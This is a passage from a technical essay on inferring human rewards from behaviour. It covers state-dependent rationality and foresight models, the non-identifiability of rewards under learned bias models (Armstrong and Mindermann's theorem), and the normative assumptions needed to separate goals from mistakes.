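More choices from the same neighbourhood would not help, since 2.65 is already the large-sample value. Bobu and colleagues therefore ask for data that are diverse as well as plentiful. They describe the problem as fundamental and expect it to get worse as the set of possible rewards grows. The flag rule requires every θ to fail, so adding rewards to the set can only remove flags. If the set includes the log-policy reward, which reproduces any behaviour exactly, some reward always fits and β measures only how decisive the person's choices are.

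### What to do after a flag

Bobu and colleagues discuss several responses, which affect the reward error differently. The robot can discard the input, which leaves its reward estimate as wrong as before. That is better than learning something false, but if the person was merely clumsy, the robot loses information about a feature it could have learned.

A robot can fall back on its prior gradually, by learning less from human input that its features explain poorly. With full demonstrations, this happens automatically as the inferred rationality β approaches 0. For corrections, the robot multiplies its usual update by the probability w that its features explain the push. Suppose someone levels the cup and accidentally lowers the arm, and the usual update would add 0.5 to the weight on closeness to the table. With w = 0.1, the robot adds 0.05. The robot still learns a little from a clumsy but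 relevant push. However, the result can be no better than the prior, and the model still has no feature for the cup's angle.

Asking the person is the only one of these responses that can supply the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for "feature traces" when β̂ falls below ε. To teach the robot about the laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance, and she repeats this in several directions. A small neural network learns a feature that decreases along each trace. The robot adds the feature to its reward with a weight of zero, then learns from the original push. Bobu and colleagues report that the resulting rewards generalised better than those from a method that learned from demonstrations, and needed much less human input. *Inducing Structure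 in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) keeps the threshold rule.

This procedure assumes that the person had a particular feature in mind when she pushed. After a false alarm she has nothing to teach, and the robot may add a feature she doesn't care about. When the robot later learns from the original push, it could give that feature some weight, which would increase the reward error.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. If the laptop's β is near zero, the person may not have been paying attention to the laptop, or she may not care about it. Demonstrations alone can't separate these explanations, so the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations. The method needs a list of candidate features from the start, so it can't find a feature that the designers left off the list.

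## Noise that varies from state to state

A single β assumes that a person is equally reliable in every situation, which is true of few people. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, cite experiments in which people planned fewer steps ahead under time pressure and stopped exploring a line of action once it led to a large loss. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, gives a practical reason to model such differences. A robot with such a model could steer a shared task towards situations where its human partner is skilled.

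Ignoring the differences can also distort the reward. Suppose a driver cares as much about a euro of fuel as about a minute of travel time. She chooses routes in the morning with β = 2 and makes fuel decisions late at night with β = 0.5. An analyst who assumes one β for both will conclude that a euro of fuel matters to her only a quarter as much as a minute of travel time.

Letting β take a different value β(s) in each state allows the model to capture real changes in reliability. But β(s) can also compensate for mistakes in the reward, and it can do so far more flexibly than a single β.

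### Solving for β one state at a time

Take a state s with two actions, and treat the action values Q(s,a) that the analyst computed from her reward as given. Let gap(s) be the value of the first action minus the value of the second, and let p(s) be the probability with which the person actually takes the first. Under the Boltzmann model, the log-odds of the first action are β(s) × gap(s). The true log-odds are logit p(s) = log(p(s)/(1 − p(s))). The two are equal if

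β(s) = logit p(s) / gap(s).

If β(s) can have any sign, this equation has a solution wherever the gap is not zero and the person sometimes takes each action. Every reward with non-zero gaps therefore fits her behaviour exactly. If the commuter takes the motorway 80% of the time, her log-odds of taking it are 1.39. A reward that makes the motorway four points better fits with β(s) = 0.35, one that makes it a hundredth of a point better fits with β(s) = 139, and one that makes it four points worse fits with β(s) = −0.35.

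A negative β means that the person tends to pick what she likes less, so most analysts rule it out. With β(s) of at least 0, a reward can fit a state exactly if it gives the higher value to the action she takes more often, whatever the size of the gap between the two values. If the reward ranks the two actions the wrong way round, the log-likelihood falls as β(s) rises from 0, so the best fit is β(s) = 0. The model then gives each action probability 0.5, for a log-likelihood of −0.693 per choice in that state, however large the gap.

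Without the size of the gap, an analyst has less information about trade-offs. Suppose the motorway saves the commuter ten minutes, which are worth €5 to her, and charges a toll of t euros. Her log-odds of taking it are 0.5 × (5 − t), so she takes it 88% of the time at a toll of €1 and 8% of the time at €10. An analyst who assumes a single β can work out the €5 from these two percentages, because the log-odds are 2 and −2.5 and only a value of €5 gives that ratio. With a separate non-negative β for each toll, any value between €1 and €10 fits perfectly. Data from tolls of €4 and €6 would narrow the range to between €4 and €6. A ranking requirement can therefore still constrain the estimate tightly if the data include many close decisions.

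The derivation takes the action values Q as given. This causes no problem if Q is calculated as though the person will choose optimally after the current action, because Q then doesn't depend on β(s). If Q instead includes the effect of her future mistakes, the analyst can calculate it from her observed behaviour and solve for β(s) in the same way. The soft Q is harder to use because β(s) affects the value of reaching s, which changes the gaps between action values at earlier decisions. If the problem has a last step, the analyst can usually still solve for β(s) by working backwards from it.

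### A reward that is wrong in one decision out of ten

A constructed example shows how much each extra freedom in the model improves the fit. A person makes many decisions between two options. In each decision, one option is worth one point more to her than the other, and she takes it 90% of the time, so her true β is log 9, or 2.20. The analyst's reward also differs by one point between the options, but in 10% of the decisions it is higher for the wrong one.

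| Reward | Rationality model | β where the ranking is right | β where it is wrong | Log-likelihood per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | β fixed at its true value | 2.20 | 2.20 | −0.501 |
| Wrong | One learned β | 1.52 | 1.52 | −0.471 |
| Wrong | β(s) at least 0 | 2.20 | 0 | −0.362 |
| Wrong | β(s) of any sign | 2.20 | −2.20 | −0.325 |
| Correct | β fixed at its true value | 2.20 | – | −0.325 |

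With β fixed at 2.20, the model's score per choice is 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 = −0.325 where the ranking is right and 0.9 log 0.1 + 0.1 log 0.9 = −2.083 where it is wrong. The weighted average is −0.501.

Learning a single β closes only 17% of the distance to the correct reward's score. The person takes the option that the analyst's reward favours in 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of decisions, which gives β = log(0.82/0.18) = 1.52. Lowering β makes the bad predictions less wrong but the good ones less accurate. A non-negative β(s) keeps the good predictions unchanged and raises the score in the remaining tenth from −2.083 to −0.693, which closes 79% of the distance. If β(s) can also be negative, the wrong reward scores exactly as well as the correct one.

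The reward is equally wrong in the first four rows, even though the fit improves from −0.501 to −0.325. An assistant that acted on this reward would pick the worse option in a tenth of the decisions and lose 0.1 points per decision on average. The person loses the same amount through her own mistakes, but hers are spread over all her decisions, while the assistant would fail every time in the same situations.

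If β(s) must be non-negative, the error can still be detected. In the misranked decisions, the model predicts a 50/50 choice, whereas the person chooses the same option 90% of the time. An analyst who saw the person face one such decision ten times and choose against the reward nine times could reasonably doubt the model's prediction, since 50/50 choices would go against the reward at least nine times out of ten only about 1% of the time. This evidence depends on repeated observations of the same state, and it disappears if β(s) may be negative.

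Held-out likelihood is little help here, because the more flexible model predicts held-out choices better even though its reward is still wrong. In a large-sample approximation, estimating a separate β for each state loses about 1/(2n) nats per choice on new data, where n is the number of observations per state. With 50 observations per state, the loss is 0.01 nats, while the gain from replacing one learned β with a non-negative β(s) is 0.11 nats.

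A β that varies by state can completely absorb a missing feature without ever being negative. The tenant's log-odds of taking flat A were 2x + 2z, with x for distance and z for quiet. Because x is always +1 or −1, this equals (2 + 2xz) × x. A reward that contains only distance therefore reproduces the log-odds exactly if β(s) is 4 when the nearer flat is also the quieter one and 0 when it is not. With all four combinations equally common, the score is −0.392, the same as for the correct reward. A single learned β reached only −0.572.

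The analyst would now describe the tenant as very careful about distance when the nearer flat is quiet and completely careless when it is noisy. The fitted model still includes her preference for quiet, but in β(s) rather than in the reward. This can happen only if the analyst recorded noise levels but left them out of the reward function. That is easy to do, since an analyst may choose a few reward features by hand and let a neural network compute β(s) from all the recorded data. The mistake would show up if the tenant had to choose between two flats equally near her work. The distance-only reward is the same for both, so the model predicts a 50% chance of each whatever β(s) is, but she would take the quieter flat 88% of the time.

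### Three options leave something to test

With three or more actions, one β(s) has to account for several log-odds at once. For any actions a, b and c in the same state,

log(P(a)/P(c)) / log(P(b)/P(c)) = (Q(a) − Q(c)) / (Q(b) − Q(c)),

where Q(a) is short for Q(s,a). β(s) multiplies the top and bottom of the left-hand side equally, so it cancels. The ratio of log-odds must match the ratio of value gaps, and no choice of β(s) can repair a mismatch. A state with m actions supplies m − 1 independent log-odds, and β(s) uses up one of them, so m − 2 ratios remain to test the reward.

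The test can be weak. Suppose the commuter takes the motorway 70% of the time, the side road 20% and the ring road 10%. Her log-odds relative to the ring road are 1.95 for the motorway and 0.69 for the side road, a ratio of 2.8. A reward that values the three routes at 2, 1 and 0 gives a ratio of 2 whatever β(s) is, so it can't fit exactly. But its best β(s), 1.06, gives probabilities of 68%, 24% and 8%, which lowers the expected log-likelihood by only 0.005 nats per choice. With the usual likelihood-ratio test, the analyst would need nearly 800 observations of this one state to have a good chance of detecting the misfit. A reward that swaps the values of the side road and the ring road lowers it by 0.099 nats, and about 40 observations would be enough. As with two actions, mistakes in the order of the rewards are much easier to detect than mistakes in their size, although many small discrepancies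 across states could add up to a detectable one.

A failed test doesn't prove the reward is wrong either, because the ratio formula holds only for Boltzmann noise. If the side road and the ring road share a bridge that the commuter avoids on windy days, her reasons for rejecting them are linked. The ratios can then shift even though the analyst has the right average value for every route.

### When β(s) multiplies the cost of a state

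So far β(s) has scaled the differences between actions at a decision. Lerner's model uses β(s) differently. It gives a whole path ξ through the environment the probability

P(ξ) = exp(−Σ β(s) c(s)) / Z,

where the sum runs over the states on the path, c(s) is the cost of being in state s, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Costs are negative rewards. Both quantities are weighted sums of the same features φ(s), with c(s) = θ_R·φ(s) for the reward and β(s) = θ_β·φ(s) for the noise.

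Only the product β(s)c(s) appears in the formula, so the model is an ordinary Boltzmann model with β = 1 and a new cost, c′(s) = β(s)c(s). Its state-dependent noise is therefore a reweighted reward, and lowering β(s) may not make choices more random. Suppose a walker can cross a muddy field at a cost of 5 or go round it at a cost of 3. With β(s) = 1 everywhere, she crosses the mud 12% of the time. An analyst who thinks she chooses at random when mud is involved might set β(s) to 0 in the field. That makes the field free to cross, and the model now predicts that she will cross it 95% of the time, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random.

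A further problem with the shared features is that the noise weights θ_β and the reward weights θ_R can be swapped without changing the fit. Lerner collects the features of a path in a matrix, Φ_ξ = Σ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ, so the exponent becomes −θ_βᵀ Φ_ξ θ_R. Because this matrix is symmetric, swapping θ_β and θ_R leaves the exponent unchanged for every path.

Suppose a robot arm's movements are described by two features, effort and closeness to a laptop. In one fit, the person's cost is effort alone and β(s) is effort plus twice the closeness, so she wants only to save effort and does so more reliably near the laptop. A second fit swaps the two expressions, so closeness to the laptop matters twice as much to her as effort. The product of cost and β(s) is the same in both, so recorded paths cannot distinguish the fits, but a robot that adopted the wrong one might carry coffee over the keyboard.

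If the paths are varied enough, these twins are the only two possibilities, apart from scale. That limit comes entirely from requiring β(s) to be a weighted sum of the same features. If β(s) could be any positive function of the state, then any positive cost c′ would fit as well as c, with β′(s) = β(s)c(s)/c′(s).

Lerner anticipates part of this, noting that the ordinary Boltzmann model can already produce any distribution over paths if the cost is suitable, so new parameters might seem redundant. He argues that separating cost from noise gives a more natural description, which is easier to optimise and interpret. But he adds that with data from only one person, the parameters are redundant, and nothing shows which vector is the reward and which is the suboptimality. The model needs data from several people who share a reward but differ in skill.

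Lerner did not run most of the experiments he describes for the model. One would have fitted it to recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and then checked whether a player that maximised the learned reward did well by the game's own reward. The only result is from a simulation in a small grid world, where the method recovered a reward vector of (0, 1) and a noise vector of (1, 100). These vectors are less than one degree apart, so swapping them would hardly change the relative weights in the reward. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about whether the method can tell reward from noise.

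### One β for each feature

The same confusion arises in Merker and colleagues' model, which has a separate β_i for each feature i. The probability of a path ξ is proportional to exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(ξ)), where θ_i is the feature's weight in the reward and φ_i(ξ) is the feature's total along the path.

Again, the likelihood contains only the products of β_i and the preference weights, so it can't separate attention from preference at any β_i, not just when β_i is near zero. Suppose the data fix the products at 2 for keeping the mug upright and 1 for avoiding the laptop. The person may care equally about both, with weights of 1 and 1, and be half as attentive to the laptop. Or she may be equally attentive to both and care half as much about the laptop. Weights of 1 and 50 also fit, with β values of 2 and 0.02.

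The data determine the direction of the weight vector when there is a single β, but not when each feature has its own non-negative β. In that case, the data show only whether the person wants more or less of each feature, and only where the product of β and the weight isn't 0. The extra parameters let every set of weights with the right signs reach the same best score, including sets that would have fitted badly with a single β. That score is no better than the one an analyst who is free to choose the weights could already reach with a single β.

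### Planning depth that changes with the traffic

Kim and colleagues let foresight, rather than β, vary with the state. They analysed two computer games. In one, 52 people crossed roads on foot within a 30-second limit, for 5,803 rounds in all. In the other, from an earlier study, 47 people overtook traffic on a three-lane highway for 4,089 rounds. They fitted a separate model to each person and tested it on maps and traffic scenarios withheld from training.

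Their starting point is adversarial IRL, or AIRL. A classifier learns to distinguish a participant's moves from those of a simulated player, and its judgement supplies the reward that the simulated player then learns to maximise. The two take turns until the simulated moves resemble the real ones. The new method, SC-AIRL, works in two stages:

1. Four simulated players learn from one shared reward, each with a different planning depth h. A player's depth is the number of future steps over which it adds up rewards directly, before it relies on a learned estimate of everything later. Depths run from 2 to 10 steps in the crossing game and from 12 to 24 on the highway. The four players have equal weight in every state.
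2. The researchers freeze the reward and the players. They then fit a small network, the router, which gives each depth a probability p(h | s) that depends on the state. The predicted policy is P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) πʰ(a | s), where πʰ is the policy of the player with depth h.

The table gives results on the withheld rounds. Accuracy is the share of moves in which the participant chose the action with the highest probability under the model.

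| Model | Crossing: log-likelihood | Crossing: accuracy | Highway: log-likelihood | Highway: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | −15.67 | 54.9% | −4.42 | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | −2.11 | 61.0% | −2.68 | 65.4% |
| Depth weights constant within a round | −1.66 | 61.7% | −1.74 | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL | −1.58 | 64.7% | −1.51 | 71.8% |
| Copying moves, with no reward | −0.95 | 68.9% | −0.62 | 79.4% |

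SC-AIRL imitates people better than the other methods that learn a reward, but the size of its improvement over standard AIRL is misleading. Each game has five actions, so guessing uniformly would give an average log-likelihood of −1.61 per move. Standard AIRL does far worse than that because it assigns almost no probability to many moves that people made. Much of SC-AIRL's improvement seems to come from less overconfident predictions, and a model with a single fixed depth achieves most of it. On the highway, participants did nothing in 79.4% of the withheld steps, so a model that always predicted "do nothing" would be more accurate than SC-AIRL. The model that copies moves directly has the best likelihood in both games, but it doesn't learn a reward.

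The model learns the reward first and the state-dependent depth second. The first stage weights all four depths equally in every state, so the router cannot influence the reward, and the second stage keeps the reward fixed. Training both together gave worse imitation. But the equal weights in effect assume that people use all four depths equally in every state. If they don't, the first stage can learn a wrong reward, and the second stage then improves the fit without correcting it.

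On the highway data, replacing the equal weights with the router while keeping the reward and the players frozen raised the log-likelihood on withheld rounds by 0.092 nats per move in each of two training runs. About 0.065 of this came from letting the weights vary with the state, and the rest came from a better set of constant weights. If the shared reward is wrong, the entire gain comes from the weights absorbing the reward's error.

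Nobody has checked SC-AIRL's learned reward against a known one. Kim and colleagues compared it with the reward from standard AIRL and found average correlations of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway. Two runs of SC-AIRL with different random seeds agreed slightly better, at about 0.80 and 0.87. The learned reward is therefore fairly stable, but it may not be correct, because both methods learn from the same moves and could share an error. Both also add a collision penalty that the researchers set themselves. Kim and colleagues say they don't treat the learned reward as the true one or apply it to environments that work differently.

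One finding suggests that the learned reward is more than a copy of the behaviour. The researchers divided the crossing game into ten kinds of situation by whether the player was on a road and how close the cars were. The reward favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six. This is plausible for people who want to get across but wait when they foresee being hit.

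The inferred depth may not measure foresight. It fell near cars in the crossing game and rose near cars on the highway. In the crossing game, the two shallower players wait 35–42% of the time near a car, and the two deeper ones wait 22–25% of the time. A router fitted to someone who waits near cars will therefore tend to select the shallower players, even if she waits for a reason other than shallow planning.

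Kim and colleagues looked for outside evidence in questionnaires. People with higher anxiety scores had inferred depths that varied less with the state (correlation −0.295, p = 0.033). The association weakened when the analysis allowed for how well people played (p = 0.108). It fell to −0.08 with a router that stopped training earlier and predicted the withheld moves better. A correlation of similar size appeared in simulated players whose depth didn't depend on the state, so differences in people's average mix of depths could explain the association.

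On the highway, more impulsive people showed a larger rise in planning depth near other cars (0.290, p = 0.048), and the association was stronger after controlling for their scores (0.423, p = 0.003). However, estimates of each person's rise agreed poorly between training runs. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that a person who always plans equally far ahead but chooses more noisily near a vehicle could produce the same apparent change in depth. Their recovery test covered only the router and held the simulated players fixed. They say that separating depth from noise would require testing the full method on independently simulated people.

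## Learned bias models, and why they can fit any reward

A bias model assumes that a person makes systematic errors as well as random ones. A planning depth fitted to someone's moves is one example. Allowing for a bias helped in the case of Alice, the procrastinator. But when an analyst learns the bias and the reward from the same choices, a single bias parameter is enough for the analyst to get the reward badly wrong without fitting the choices any worse.

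### Patience and value on one ridge

A person chooses repeatedly between 1 point now and r points after k steps. She discounts by γ per step, so the later reward is worth γᵏr to her today. At β = 1, her log-odds of waiting are

log(P(wait)/P(now)) = γᵏr − 1.

The analyst wants to know r but must also learn γ. If every choice in her data has the same delay k, r and γ enter the likelihood only through γᵏr. At k = 5, this discounted value is 0.59 both for a patient person who values the later outcome as much as the immediate point (γ = 0.9, r = 1) and for an impatient person who values it about nineteen times as much (γ = 0.5, r = 18.9).

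All pairs (r, γ) with the same value of log r + k log γ fit equally well. On a plot of log r against log γ, these pairs form a straight line with slope −k, and the likelihood has a ridge along that line. More choices at the same delay make the ridge narrower but don't shorten it.

A different delay gives a line with a different slope, and the two lines cross at one point:

| Model | Waits at k = 5 | Waits at k = 1 |
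|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, r = 1 | 40% | 47.5% |
| γ = 0.5, r = 18.9 | 40% | 99.98% |

If she waits 47.5% of the time at k = 1, the discounted values at the two delays are 0.9 and 0.59. Their ratio is γ⁴ = 0.656, so γ is 0.9 and r is 1. If β is also unknown, the log-odds are β(γᵏr − 1) and the analyst needs a third delay. With delays of one, two and three steps, the analyst can solve for γ using (L₁ − L₂)/(L₂ − L₃) = 1/γ, where Lₖ is the log-odds at delay k, and then for β and r.

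This works only if the person's discounting has the form the analyst assumed. Suppose she discounts hyperbolically, with a weight of 1/(1 + k) at delay k, and r is 3. The later reward is then worth 1.5 to her at a delay of one step and 0.5 at five. An exponential model with γ = 0.76 and r = 1.97 reproduces both values, so the analyst sees a perfect fit but underestimates r by a third. Testing a third delay might not expose the error, since at two steps the model predicts that the person waits 53% of the time and she actually waits 50%. A choice with no delay would expose it more clearly, because discounting then has no effect. The person takes the r points 88% of the time, while the model predicts 73%.

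The analyst could respond by replacing γᵏ with a separate weight, w(k), for each delay. Choices between a point now and a delayed reward then determine only the products w(k)r, so she can double r and halve the weight for every delay without changing the fit, however many delays she has observed. Only choices without a delay can determine r, because w(0) is 1 by definition.

### A planner for every reward

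Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, remove every such restriction, so a planner p may be any function from rewards to policies. They also assume ideal data, in which the analyst knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, which specifies what she would do in every state. A pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

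Their theorem is that for every policy π and reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p return π for every reward.

By the theorem, even perfect knowledge of behaviour rules out no reward. It rules out only planners that could not produce the behaviour from any reward. The planner model can therefore absorb all of the error in a wrong reward, which then fits the behaviour as well as the right one.

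Both proofs take one line, but they have a consequence for anyone who hopes to average over planners instead of choosing one. The likelihood of a reward is then

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), where the sum runs over all planners.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that P(π | R) is undefined until someone supplies P(p), the prior over planners. Suppose the analyst tries to stay neutral by treating all planners as equally likely. If there are N possible policies, a randomly drawn planner maps any given reward to each policy with probability 1/N. P(π | R) is then 1/N for every reward, so observing the policy doesn't change her beliefs about the reward.

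Adding more environments doesn't help either. Varying the delay worked because the same γ had to apply at every delay, but an unrestricted planner can treat each environment differently.

### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs that they call degenerate. The table applies them to the commuter who takes the side road on school mornings and the motorway on all others. The reward R_π assigns 1 to the action she takes in each state and 0 to every other action.

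| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about her | What an assistant would do with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing | Anything |
| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | She wants exactly what she does | Copy her, mistakes included |
| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | She wants to avoid everything she does, and always fails | Avoid whatever she does |

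All three planners reproduce her behaviour, the indifferent one by construction. The greedy planner picks the only action worth 1, and the anti-greedy planner picks the only action worth −1. The greedy pair closely resembles the log-policy reward, which is also built from a record of behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to measure how much harm this ambiguity could do. Regret is the difference between the highest total an assistant could have earned under the person's true reward and the total it did earn. They borrow a bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that see only a distorted version of their reward. For any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward.

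The proof pairs each reward with its negative. Let R be the reward with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, whose totals are M and m. An assistant that earns V under R has a regret of M − V. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −m, the assistant earns −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

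Suppose one of two routes is four points better for the commuter, and the assistant doesn't know which. Always booking the motorway risks a regret of 4, while tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 2 whichever route is better, which is the bound. Observing her can't improve this guarantee while the planner is unrestricted, because for every pair (p, R) that fits her behaviour, another pair with reward −R fits equally well.

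The bound concerns the worst case, which may be a reward that nobody would take seriously. An analyst who thinks the commuter is very unlikely to hate every route she chooses can expect much lower regret. The analyst still needs a reason to think this is unlikely, and the obvious candidate is Occam's razor.

### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A prior based on it halves an object's probability for each extra bit in that program. Such priors often avoid the limits set by "no free lunch" theorems, which show that learning is impossible without assumptions, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they fail to do so when we infer a reward and a bias model together.

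If (p, R) is the simplest pair compatible with the person's policy π, one short instruction, "apply p to R", yields π. A few more lines turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair, they wrap π in a function that ignores its input and add a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, they define a reward that runs π and checks whether the action matches, then add a search for the action that maximizes this reward. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most some constant c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair.

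Reversing the person's values also adds only two minus signs to the program. The negative of a planner p, written −p, maps each reward R to p(−R). Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(R), so (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R).

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the one-character program "0" and every other pair needs an enormously long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language c-reasonable if their constructions never add more than c bits in it, and their proofs hold for such languages. But they leave it to intuition how small c should be. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, had objected that a similar constant in the submitted version could be large and asked for an upper bound, but the published version doesn't give one.

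If the two minus signs add c = 10 bits, the prior favours the true pair over its reversal by 1,024 to 1, and observing behaviour can't change those odds because both pairs predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity can't separate a reward from its negative by a wide margin. Their conclusion that complexity fails to distinguish the two holds only if a difference of c bits counts as a tie.

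Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the pair a sensible person would endorse is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their arguments concerns anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers shift people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for her and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what counts as rational, both across cultures and with their own earlier judgements, and that thousands of years of thinking about rationality have produced no simple recipe for separating goals from errors.

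This argument has a gap. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. If that program runs the person's real planner on her real reward, then the real pair is also among the simplest, and may even be slightly simpler than the degenerate ones. This is possible even if her biases are complicated, because they make the policy complicated too.

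The point about disagreement is stronger. If two judges know everything a person would do and still differ about which of her actions are mistakes, then her policy doesn't determine which are mistakes, and a planner-reward pair that does must contain extra information. A simplicity prior might still give one judge's version higher probability. That depends on whether goals plus a planner are the shortest description of human behaviour, which nobody knows.

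Changing the measure of simplicity does little to exclude these pairs. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it still allows a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in half the states and the greedy pair in the rest.

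### Prediction runs out before the problem does

In a 2015 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar view informally. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, an analyst has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought even this problem was wide open.

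Analysts normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but the complete table already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly. An assistant that acts on those predictions does what the person would have done. To do better, it has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and that information is in the error model. As Christiano writes, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." If the commuter took the side road by mistake, a good assistant would steer her back to the motorway, but doing so would be a serious mistake if she were on a school run.

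He doubted that describing how people depart from their goals would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. Evolution shaped the brain, so the most principled answer to what the brain optimises is probably reproductive success, which is not what the analyst wants to know.

Christiano thought inferring goals could work in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He expected the approach to work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

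### What behaviour leaves out

Real planners are not arbitrary. Nobody ignores what they want or reliably picks what they like least. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, but they call this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the reward or the planner that the analyst can't deduce from observed behaviour.

Ruling out absurd planners may still leave plausible ones that imply opposite rewards, as their poker example shows. A player holds a full house, and her opponent, Bob, can beat it only with an unlikely pair of tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think, based on the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Both planners are plausible, yet the two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this hand. Observing a hand in which she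 knew Bob's cards would help to distinguish the two explanations, but only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

Everitt and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a loose restriction is enough. They allow the observed reward to be wrong in at most two states. Even so, they construct cases with n risky states in which an agent that weighs its uncertainty correctly loses 1 − 1/n points per step in the long run, out of a possible 1. With ten risky states, it loses 0.9 points per step. The state that looks best may be one of the two corrupted ones, and the state that is truly best may be the other.

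A second objection is that people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and largely agree. *Normative assumptions*, a post on the same planner-and-reward model, observes that almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias rather than a value, and that such judgements often seem to predict behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too, so the agreement must come from shared assumptions.

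The reply is sound, but if people share these assumptions, an analyst can build them into a model, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the result to be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann also say that people don't learn the assumptions from observations, but their proof doesn't show this. It covers only behaviour, and people also know from their own experience what it is like to want to do something and fail.

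Asking people what they want still requires assumptions. Saying "I'd like somewhere quiet" is also an action, and for any reward, some planner would produce it. Treating a sincere answer as evidence of a preference is a normative assumption too, though few analysts would hesitate to make it. A companion post, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, considers what people say, feel and tell themselves as sources of such assumptions. It acknowledges that human values are inconsistent and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently.

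Looking inside the person does not by itself identify their reward either. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine whose entire algorithm is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press another button until the outsider presses the switch again. An observer who knows this could still say that the machine wants the first button pressed and the switch disrupts it, or that it wants the second pressed and the switch frees it. In a later talk, Armstrong makes the same point about a diagram of an agent with parts labelled "knowledge" and "preferences". If someone erased the labels, a reader could swap those two and the diagram would work as before. When a questioner suggested a richer notion of preference, Armstrong agreed that it was needed and said that each added assumption rules out many possibilities, but not yet all but one. He hoped that a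 modest set of assumptions would let researchers use the psychological literature on biases for the rest.

Analysts often make normative assumptions without noticing. Armstrong's example is a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article that should have stayed. She calls this a bug and fixes it, but the fix adds her own view of what counts as clickbait to the program. An analyst does the same thing when she fits a flexible bias model, finds that the commuter apparently hates her own children, and tries another starting point. She is probably right to try again, but her decision is based on her own assumptions about what parents want rather than on the likelihood.

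Later work mostly accepts the theorem and looks for assumptions or data strong enough to infer the reward. One experiment starts its learned planners close to noisy rationality. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much the choice of assumption affects what can be inferred. If the analyst assumes only that a learner has no regret, meaning that its average shortfall against the best policy disappears over time, she can infer its preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing about how it ranks the other actions. If she assumes Boltzmann rationality, she can bound the error in the whole reward function, though the bound depends on how often the learner visits each state. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know the exact value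 of every action, and a person who is still learning does not.

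## An experiment in which prediction and reward recovery came apart

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that any reward can be paired with some planner that fits the observed behaviour, but a real learning algorithm might never find the absurd pairs. A neural network trained on thousands of tasks could settle on a sensible planner and a sensible reward because they are easier to learn. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people whose rewards they knew. They compared the inferred rewards with the true ones and measured how well each fitted model predicted behaviour on new maps, and found that the model that predicted best had one of the worst inferred rewards.

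### Twelve simulated people on a grid

Each simulated person moves around a 14×14 grid with walls, where seven squares carry a reward or a penalty. She can step in any of four directions or stay where she is, and a step sometimes slips sideways. *Supervised Reward Inference*, which reran the benchmark with the original code, reports three settings that the 2019 paper omits. The person starts at the centre, the slip setting is 0.2, and γ is 0.95.

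Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of person by altering value iteration, a standard algorithm that finds the best plan by repeatedly updating each square's value from its neighbours' values.

- The optimal person plans perfectly.
- The naive hyperbolic discounter sets off for a large reward, passes a small one on the way and stops there.
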